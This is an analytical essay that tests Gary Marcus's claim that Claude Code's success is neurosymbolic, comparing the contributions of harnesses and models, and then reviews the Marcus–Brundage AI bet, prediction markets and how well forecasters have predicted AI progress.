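"Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," Marcus wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He pointed to a "3,167 line kernel" called print.ts, which he described as largely one big IF-THEN conditional, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a loop that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognised. He thought Anthropic had found that a language model was too erratic to trust with matching patterns.

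According to *Inside Claude Code*, a guide to the program's structure, print.ts runs "headless" mode, which Anthropic's documentation describes as a way to use Claude Code non-interactively, for example from a script. The file's message loop handles requests to interrupt the agent, switch models or shut down. Someone who opens Claude Code and types a request normally uses a different part of the program.

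Marcus linked to *The Snake That Ate Itself*, an article that gives the same figures as evidence of bad engineering. The figures describe one function inside print.ts, which also handles rate limits, signing in to Amazon's cloud service and loading plugins. A programmer quoted in the article thought it should have been eight to ten modules. *Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) identifies the 486 as cyclomatic complexity, roughly a count of the decisions in the code. Programmers usually treat a high number as a warning that the code will be hard to test. Marcus acknowledged in a footnote that the symbolic code was "a mess".

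The main loop is in another file, query.ts, which has 1,729 lines. In *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, 0xlumos found that interactive and headless sessions both use this loop. It is an ordinary agent loop that repeats until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit.

*Claude Code Exposed* (2026) describes the rules in this loop. Before each call to the model, the software shortens the history if necessary, starting with the methods that need the least computation. If those don't free enough space, it has a Claude model write a summary. A user can add a rule that stops the agent from finishing until the tests pass. Another rule ends the work if the model keeps going but produces almost nothing new.

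These rules support Marcus's view better than print.ts does. A rule that rejects unfinished work can make the model try again instead of failing, which matters a lot in a long task. But the rules are for managing a model and contain little knowledge about programming. The model still decides which file to open, what is wrong with it and what to write.

Explicit rules can also fail. *The Snake That Ate Itself* quotes a comment in the leaked code about the step that summarises old history. This step had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions, and the software kept retrying, wasting about 250,000 model calls a day until a three-line change fixed it.

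### What counts as neurosymbolic?

Many readers of Marcus's essay thought he had mistaken ordinary engineering for a scientific advance. One joked about learning that software developers "going about their day jobs" were neurosymbolic engineers, and complained that Marcus seemed to have relied on the linked article instead of reading the code. Another pointed out that, by the same standard, checking users' passwords at login would make ChatGPT neurosymbolic.

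The password objection is a serious problem for the contrast Marcus wants to draw between language models, which fail, and hybrids, which work better. If any conventional code around a model makes it a hybrid, then ChatGPT was already a hybrid when Marcus was collecting its mistakes, and those mistakes count against hybrids too. A sceptic could also credit every success to the code and blame every failure on the model, and then no result could prove the sceptic wrong.

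Marcus has sometimes used a very broad definition. In posts on X, he counted code interpreters, tool use and "symbolic harnesses" as vindication, and described Claude Code as having 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code. The line count means little, since *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compared the source code of eleven harnesses and found that most of the code in the commercial ones served purposes other than completing tasks, such as safety, the user interface and extensions.

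A more useful definition would require explicit rules to do part of the reasoning, which would exclude a login screen. Lean does this when it rejects an invalid proof, and a compiler does it when it reports that two parts of a program are incompatible. Claude Code would still qualify, because it runs compilers and tests. But programmers had used those tools for decades before language models, and in Claude Code the model decides when to run them and what to do about the errors.

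Language models also seem to have written much of the symbolic part. Boris Cherny, the lead engineer of Claude Code, said in March 2026 that Claude Code was "100% written by Claude Code", according to *The Snake That Ate Itself*. People directed the work, so this doesn't show that a model could have designed the harness alone. But it makes the rules and the network harder to treat as rival sources of progress.

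Marcus replied to his critics that he saw Claude Code as an important step "with many more to go". He asked one of them where they had been for the last quarter of a century, while he was "getting hammered" for saying that deep learning was not enough. He had argued for combining neural networks with symbols since 2001, and prominent researchers had rejected the idea. His essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2020, "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." According to Scientific American, Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

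Marcus therefore deserves credit for saying early that networks would need other tools. But he could still be wrong about why Claude Code is better than its predecessors, since both models and the software around them had improved for years.

### Changing one thing at a time

A researcher can separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it by testing an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each in a simple harness and in a full one. The scores in this example are invented.

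| | Simple harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | 35% |
| Newer model | 50% | 80% |

The newer model adds 30 percentage points in the simple harness and 45 in the full one (reading down the columns). The full harness adds 15 points to the older model and 30 to the newer one (reading across the rows).

Changing both raises the score by 60 points, from 20% to 80%. Changing only the model adds 30 points, and changing only the harness adds 15. The other 15 appear only when both change, perhaps because the newer model can use tools that confused the older one. Statisticians call this an interaction, and there is no correct way to divide it between model and harness. Including those 15 points, a believer in scaling could correctly credit the newer model with 45 points, and a sceptic could correctly credit the full harness with 30.

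The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. The full harness multiplies the older model's score by 1.75 and the newer model's by 1.6, so in ratios it seems to help the older model slightly more. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores, not just a summary.

Such an experiment still wouldn't show that the symbolic part of the harness was responsible, because the full harness might do better by giving the model clearer written instructions. To test Marcus's explanation, someone would have to remove the explicit rules and leave everything else in place. Anthropic appears to be able to do something similar, since *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source* describes a switch in Claude Code that turns off harness features for comparison.

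### Coding agents and novelists

The simplest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, for running commands. Its developers reported a score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing existing programs. In spring 2026, the reported scores for three much larger harnesses were 77.6% for OpenHands, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for OpenAI's Codex.

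The four harnesses ran different models, so we can't use these figures to rank the harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent may have done well because it had a better model than some of the others. But the figures show that an agent can reach this level without hundreds of thousands of lines of symbolic code. Repairs are also fairly small jobs, and a longer project might depend more on features such as memory.

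Barbaste and colleagues also describe a system that improves a harness automatically. It started with a harness much like Mini-SWE-Agent and eventually produced one that scored 71.9% on the same test. The improvement came from new tools, long-term memory and software that runs between the model's steps. Changing the model's general instructions did not help by itself. The finished harness also worked with other families of models. This supports Marcus's view that the surrounding software matters, though nobody had to design the improvements by hand.

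Other comparisons, which changed the model and kept the software simple, show that better models improve what a simple harness can do. Scott Alexander tried Marcus's old questions on a later version of GPT-3 with no harness, and it got more than half of them right. In Carlini's compiler project, successive versions of Claude Opus went from barely producing a working compiler to producing one that could compile Linux. The harness may have changed a little between those attempts, but the agents had no central planner at the end, and small changes in the software can't explain such a large difference in results.

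Wan and Chen's experiment with long stories is close to a real version of the invented table, because they tested two models, each with a rolling summary and then with a structured record. At 100,000 words, using the record instead of the summary reduced reported contradictions per 10,000 words by 4.6 for DeepSeek's model and 2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 Luna had 2.4 fewer than DeepSeek's model with the summary, but the difference disappeared with the record. A better harness therefore made up for a weaker model in keeping the story consistent. The experiment can't show whether the same is true of style or plot, which a record of characters and events does much less to improve.

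### The Tufts robots

Marcus cited an experiment from Tufts University as further support in another essay, *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle from Apple's study, with blocks in place of disks. A hybrid system solved the three-block version in 95% of attempts, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system.

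The neural system was π<sub>0</sub>, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Duggan and colleagues trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games with three blocks and half starting from random legal positions. The hybrid was trained on only 50 demonstrations, each showing a single block being moved rather than a complete game. It derived symbolic rules from these, and a conventional planning program used the rules to find the right sequence of moves. Small neural networks carried out each move.

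| | Hybrid | π<sub>0</sub> alone | π<sub>0</sub> with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks | 78% | 0% | 0% |

With three blocks, most of the gap between π<sub>0</sub> and the hybrid comes from inaccurate movements. If each of the puzzle's seven moves has an independent 87% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is about 38%, close to the 34% that π<sub>0</sub> achieved. For the hybrid, a 99% chance per move gives a 93% chance of completing the puzzle, close to the 95% it achieved. Duggan and colleagues also found that π<sub>0</sub> failed mainly because it could not position the gripper accurately, not because it lost track of the sequence.

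The last column confirms that planning was not the main problem. Duggan and colleagues trained another version of π<sub>0</sub> to follow step-by-step commands and gave it a perfect plan, but it never finished a game. So adding symbolic planning to a neural model is not always enough. The hybrid also had other advantages, including a separate program that located the blocks, and human labels showing how the demonstrations fitted together. The 95% and 34% are therefore results for two whole systems, and the gap between them doesn't measure what the planner contributed.

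The four-block game is better evidence for Marcus. Neither system was trained on it. With an 87% success rate per move, π<sub>0</sub> should have completed the 15 moves about 12% of the time, but it never did. It seemed to repeat the movements it had learned for three blocks, whereas the hybrid could work out a new plan from its rules. Training the hybrid also used about one-eightieth as much energy as the additional training of π<sub>0</sub>.

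But π<sub>0</sub> is a small model for controlling robots, not a leading language model. When Duggan and colleagues showed GPT-5 pictures of the starting position and the goal, 84% of its plans were perfect and the other 16% were invalid. A planning program is more reliable, but the two smaller models they tried never produced a valid plan. Marcus cautions that the hybrid was purpose-built, and says he would like a general system that could work out what it needs for each task.

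Other robot experiments isolate the effect of the symbolic part better. *SkipVLA* (2026) tested two neural models on a real robot, each with and without a conventional planner that took over some of the movements. The planner cut the energy used in successful attempts by an average of 52.4% with one model and 29.1% with the other, so the size of the benefit depended on the model. *NS-VLA* (2026) added a symbolic plan to an existing neural design, and success on a real robot rose from 40% to 60%, over 100 attempts with each system. The new system also had extra training, so the plan may not account for the whole improvement.

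In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model looked around a simulated home and wrote down the relevant facts, and a search program then worked out what to do. This method succeeded on at least 90% of tasks in two test environments and did better than the model alone at every model size tested. A small model with the search program was more reliable than a much larger model working alone.

These tasks suit a planner because a person or program can list the objects, the possible actions and the goal. A compiler helps with part of programming in a similar way, by applying exact rules for what is valid code. No program has comparable rules for what a customer wants, or for whether a character's decision in chapter 30 is believable.

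### Did anyone believe in pure scaling?

A language model can't run a test or open a file without a harness, and in several experiments, adding an explicit record or planner improved results with the model unchanged. This counts against the literal version of the pure scaling claim, that a large enough language model needs no other kind of software.

A more modest version is that better models produce most of the progress, and that a small general-purpose harness is enough to use them. The comparisons don't refute this, and the results from Mini-SWE-Agent and the compiler project support it, at least for programming. Wan and Chen's stories and the robot experiments show that on some tasks a better harness can help as much as a better model.

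Marcus can point to people who seemed to hold the literal version. Hinton's remark that deep learning would do everything comes close, as does Nando de Freitas's declaration in 2022 that "the game is over". But both are short remarks about how to build intelligence, and neither rules out an AI system using a compiler, as human programmers do. Sutton objects to building human ideas about reasoning into the system, which need not conflict with a model learning when to run a program. Even Jakub Pachocki's view, which is close to pure scaling, allows for methods that use what the network has learned.

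So Marcus is right that influential researchers dismissed hybrids, but most of them were dismissing hand-built symbolic reasoning, which is a small part of what makes Claude Code work. To show they were wrong about such reasoning, someone would need to add it to a leading model and get better results than the same model gets with ordinary tools, on tasks as varied as those in the bet with Brundage.

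## Bets, forecasts and expert surveys

Betting on the future of AI makes it harder for either side to avoid admitting a mistake, because both must agree on a deadline, a description of success and a judge. Marcus and Brundage's bet has a firm deadline, the end of 2027, but its descriptions of success leave a great deal to the judges' discretion.

### Precise bets and loose ones

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who expected advanced AI to arrive later than many others did, offered a much more precise bet. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they offered even odds that at most one event on a list would happen before 2026. The list included a model scoring above 80% on every part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* gives detailed criteria for each event, so anyone can check the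 MMLU result by looking up published scores.

Manifold is a prediction market, a website where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. The share price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, though most trading there uses play money. In early 2025, the price implied an 8% chance that Barnett and Besiroglu would win.

Such a precise bet may not settle the argument, because a model can do well on a multiple-choice exam and still lack the ability in dispute. Marcus and Brundage bet on the abilities themselves, but nobody can look up whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber". The term might mean as good as a typical winner, as good as a finalist, or good enough for a jury to take seriously.

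"Reliably" is just as ambiguous. On *ViBench 2.0*, the best agent delivered a fully working product in 65% of builds. That rate fails if the judges require nine successes in ten. If they let a system try three times and submit its best attempt, the same rate gives it about a 96% chance of producing at least one working program, assuming the attempts are independent.

Some bets need little interpretation even without a numerical score. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a $100 bet that Scott Alexander made with a reader in June 2022. He bet that by June 2025 AI would master "image compositionality", meaning it could follow instructions such as putting a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right. Anyone can check such a picture at a glance, which isn't possible with a 10,000-line program.

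### A market that replaced "bug-free"

A Manifold user set up a market on Marcus's 2022 prediction about code but changed the wording, calling "bug-free" both "silly" and "untestable". The market, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, resolves to "yes" if an AI can write a program of at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a human's version would have.

The author also dropped the ban on gluing libraries together, after admitting they didn't know what Marcus meant by it. Under the revised terms, an AI can use libraries as much as ordinary programmers do. It doesn't have to handle specialised work, such as highly secure code, as long as it can handle typical projects such as websites.

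In July 2025 traders gave this an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2029. That doesn't mean they gave Marcus an 80% chance of being wrong, because the market doesn't require a bug-free program. At the industry-average defect rates in McConnell's handbook, a human-written program of 10,000 lines has between 10 and 250 defects, so an AI program with 20 could satisfy the market.

The weaker standard is more useful to software buyers, but it still requires judgement. The author will have to decide whether many small bugs are worse than a few serious ones, and admits that this will be a "subjective impression".

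The Manifold market *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* keeps Marcus's wording, and its creator plans to use a novel published after the model's training. Traders put the chance at 96% in April 2025. One trader who disagreed had given ChatGPT a very short story in which a man hears the patients of a mental hospital chanting "10, 10, 10". He looks through a hole in the fence, a stick pokes him in the eye, and the chant changes to "11, 11, 11". ChatGPT found no particular meaning in the numbers, and the trader expected progress to level off. By early 2025 someone had posted DeepSeek R1's answer, which explained that the patients were counting their victims. The story may have been in R1's training data, which is a good reason to test models on a novel published after their training.

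### What the odds imply

Brundage stakes $20,000 to win $2,000. If *p* is his chance of winning, his average gain in dollars is

2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*)

This is zero when *p* is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. On average, Brundage gains only if his chance of winning is higher than that, and Marcus gains if it is lower. We can therefore infer very little about Marcus's own view from his acceptance, since he could have thought Brundage's chance was 5% or 85%.

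The money is also only a rough guide to Brundage's confidence. Marcus and Brundage both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result determines only who picks the charities. The break-even point is still 91%, because Brundage risks control of ten times as much money as he might gain. But losing hurts less if the money goes to a good cause anyway, and both men said they wanted to contribute to public discussion, so someone who was 80% confident might have accepted.

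Brundage loses if AI fails at three or more of the ten tasks. If the tasks were independent and AI were equally likely to succeed at each, it would need about an 89% chance on each task for Brundage to have a 91% chance of winning. But prize-level books and screenplays look much harder than most of the other tasks. If AI fails at both, Brundage wins only if it succeeds at all eight others.

| Chance of success on each of the other eight tasks | Brundage's chance of winning |
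|---|---|
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
| 99% | 92% |

These figures are too low if the tasks tend to succeed or fail together. They probably do, because a stronger model would help with several at once, and a panel that is lenient about obituaries may also be lenient about legal briefs. In the extreme case, where all eight succeed or all eight fail, a 90% chance on each would give Brundage a 90% chance overall.

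Forecasters thought early on that he would lose. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus's *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% chance that AI would achieve at least three of Marcus's earlier set of tasks before 2030, which would have been enough for Musk to win the bet Marcus offered him in 2022. The forecasts are compatible because the 2022 bet has a later deadline and includes no prize-winning books or films.

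### The ten tasks in December 2026

In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that, of the ten tasks, the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he did not go through them one by one. Two reviews of past forecasts provide some of the evidence needed to do that. In August, Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who analysed OpenAI's loss figures for METR, scored ten of her own predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026). In October, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared many people's forecasts with what had happened.

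| Task | Best evidence | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Indirect: most of the leading models' errors on *Humanity's First Exam* were visual | Uncertain |
| Read new novels | Controlled tests of whole books | Likely on plot, uncertain on motives |
| Write *New York Times*-quality obituaries | Indirect: Mollick finds simple hallucinations rare in the newest model, but Epoch AI's tests found serious errors of judgement | Possible |
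| Master almost any new video game | Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, but agents do badly at *Slay the Spire 2* beyond the easiest level | Partly met |
| Write legal briefs without invented cases | Indirect: software can look up every case a brief cites | Probably feasible |
| Build bug-free programs | Benchmarks and company projects | Not shown for non-expert users |
| Write Pulitzer-level books | Blind comparisons of short passages only | No sign of success |
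| Write Oscar-level screenplays | Indirect: Cotra still considered AI agents' writing poor in August | No sign of success |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries | Solutions to a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics | Arguable |
| Convert proofs into checkable form | Meta's agents converted material from 26 textbooks | Close |

The test for converting proofs is narrower than the word "arbitrary" suggests. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, he and Ernest Davis discussed a softer version, which became part of the bet. The 20 test papers may rely only on theorems and definitions that are already in formal libraries, or that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to them, so a system does not have to formalise a whole field first. But it must succeed on all 20 papers, and a system that converts 95% of papers would pass only about 36% of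 the time.

Other results suggest that current systems are good enough to attempt the test. Planned Obsolescence reports that AI agents found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, each accepted by a formal checker. This total doesn't show how often the agents failed, whereas the judges will count every failure among the 20 papers.

The discovery task has changed most since 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. These results easily match prize-winning human work in difficulty. The judges will have to decide whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science, and whether answering other people's questions is "paradigm-shifting". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind,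 quoted in Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, has suggested a higher benchmark for AGI, which is to invent new hypotheses or conjectures and not only prove existing ones.

The evidence on games is more mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps spread over several months, and Fable was much faster at *FireRed* in June. But both games are old, and people have written many guides to them. The bet requires a system to play almost any new game, learning the basics in minutes or hours. *Slay the Spire 2* is a better test because it is more recent. Agents with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

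For films, obituaries and legal briefs, the verdict may depend on whether the judges want a demonstration, since the bet requires only that a task be feasible at modest cost. Cotra had trouble with a similar question when she scored her own prediction that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Every component seemed to exist, but she could find no documented case of an AI doing the whole job. Two AI models that helped her with the scoring disagreed about whether it had probably happened, and she marked the prediction as unclear. The bet's judges, however, can commission a trial and have months to do so.

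Brundage has exactly the eight successes he needs if a reader resolves every doubt in his favour and counts every task except the books and screenplays, but a reader who requires a public demonstration of every condition may agree with Marcus that he has none.

### How well have forecasters done?

In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, published at the start of that year, Marcus (2025) predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year, and said he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none. Taylor scored the prediction as correct, judging that AI could perhaps pass the reading task but could not do four.

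Marcus's prediction was cautious enough that many people more optimistic about AI would have agreed with it. In September 2025, traders on a related question in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* put the chance that any AI would solve more than four tasks that year at only 28%. Suppose a sceptic had put it at 3%. The sceptic would then have given Marcus a 97% chance of being right, compared with the traders' 72%. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now raise the weight they give the sceptic's view only from 50% to about 57%.

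Still, of the 12 predictions about 2025 on Taylor's list, Marcus's was the only one that Taylor scored as simply correct. Most of the other forecasters expected too much. For example, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, although OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about eight months after the year ended. Taylor warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be those who expect fast progress, so the list is not a fair sample of opinion.

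Larger surveys with numerical questions have produced smaller errors, or errors in the other direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing programs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
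| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most respondents came through the social media account and newsletter of AI Digest, a site about AI progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were therefore more optimistic about AI's abilities than the general public, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 did about as well on the survey as those who expected them later, so accurate forecasts of next year's benchmarks are weak evidence that someone is right about general intelligence.

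Todd found bigger underestimates over a longer period. In August 2025, as a member of a forecasting panel, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 agents would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours, and agents reached that level in April. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were the furthest off. AI experts also underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

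Todd's phrase "almost everyone" is a slight exaggeration. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters had correctly predicted a FrontierMath score of about 40% by the end of 2025. Months after they made that forecast, Todd still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. He attributes some of his mistakes to doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue. He also says he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, since both are a doubling.

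Cotra's forecasts are easier to assess because she gave probabilities. For each of five subjects, she chose an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing in 2026, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. If her probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August it had done two or three of the easier ones and arguably one of the harder ones, with four and a half months left. She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

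The harder task that AI had arguably done was to write a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or computer science journal. Agents had produced good enough results, but several people told Cotra that the agents could not explain the work well enough to write the paper. She decided that her prediction had been wrong "in spirit", because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics.

The gap between finding a proof and writing it up matters for the bet. Forecasters have underestimated AI most clearly on mathematics, programming and revenue, where results are easy to measure. Cotra notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Her record and Todd's are therefore good reasons to expect AI to succeed at the proofs task by the end of 2027, but much weaker reasons to expect a great novel.

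### What AI researchers think

The best-known survey on scaling supports Marcus. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

This shows that doubt about scaling is common among researchers and not unique to Marcus. But "current AI approaches" is vague. One respondent might have taken it to mean larger language models, while another might have included reinforcement learning and agents with tools. Those who answered "unlikely" may also disagree about what is missing, since some may think neural networks need better memory and others may want explicit rules. The question was also about AGI, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect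 AI to write excellent programs.

Researchers have been poor at predicting dates. In December 2024, more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences were surveyed on when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years after the survey. Todd also did badly on this question, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027.

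A 28-year error is a good reason to distrust the same experts' dates for other achievements. It doesn't show that they are wrong about scaling, because the progress in mathematics also came from reinforcement learning, tools and large teams of agents. Researchers who expected those methods to take decades were wrong about the pace, but could still be right that larger networks alone would not have been enough.

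### Who has moved the goalposts?

Each side accuses the other of changing its predictions once they start to look wrong. Marcus's wording has become narrower in places. In 2022 he made predictions about "AI". In a later list for 2029, which Manifold turned into a market, he predicts that "pure LLMs" (language models on their own) will still hallucinate and make stupid errors, but that "alternative architectures may do better". If Marcus counts coding agents as neurosymbolic, their successes can't refute the later predictions.

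Agents can still refute Marcus's earlier claims, since the bet with Brundage refers to "AI systems" and he has not tried to exclude agents from it. The change to the proofs task also made that task easier for AI. Marcus sometimes admits mistakes, as when he wrote in 2025 that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", and that progress came within about a year. His count of "approximately zero" would be more convincing if he explained why the results in mathematics do not qualify.

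Other sceptics have included loopholes in their forecasts from the start. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that AI will still not generate important scientific breakthroughs by the end of 2027, "except by accident". Anyone defending that prediction can call a breakthrough an accident. Some of Lunt's other forecasts are easier to test, such as the predictions that AI will not be writing good books and that it will beat a wide variety of video games it has never played.

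Musk has repeatedly moved his date. In 2024 he gave the end of 2025. Taylor quotes him in 2025 as saying that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". On 31 August 2026 he predicted superhuman performance at "anything digital" by the end of 2027. Marcus complains that Musk pushes the date back without acknowledging that the earlier forecast failed, and says Musk has not responded to two offers of a million-dollar bet.

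It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, or to replace a bad question, as the creator of the market on code did. The market's creator announced the new standard in advance, so traders knew what they were betting on. The judges of the bet with Brundage could likewise publish in advance how many programs they will test, how many bugs they will tolerate and who will read the novels. If they wait until they have seen the results, the losing side will have some reason to say that they chose the standard to fit the results.
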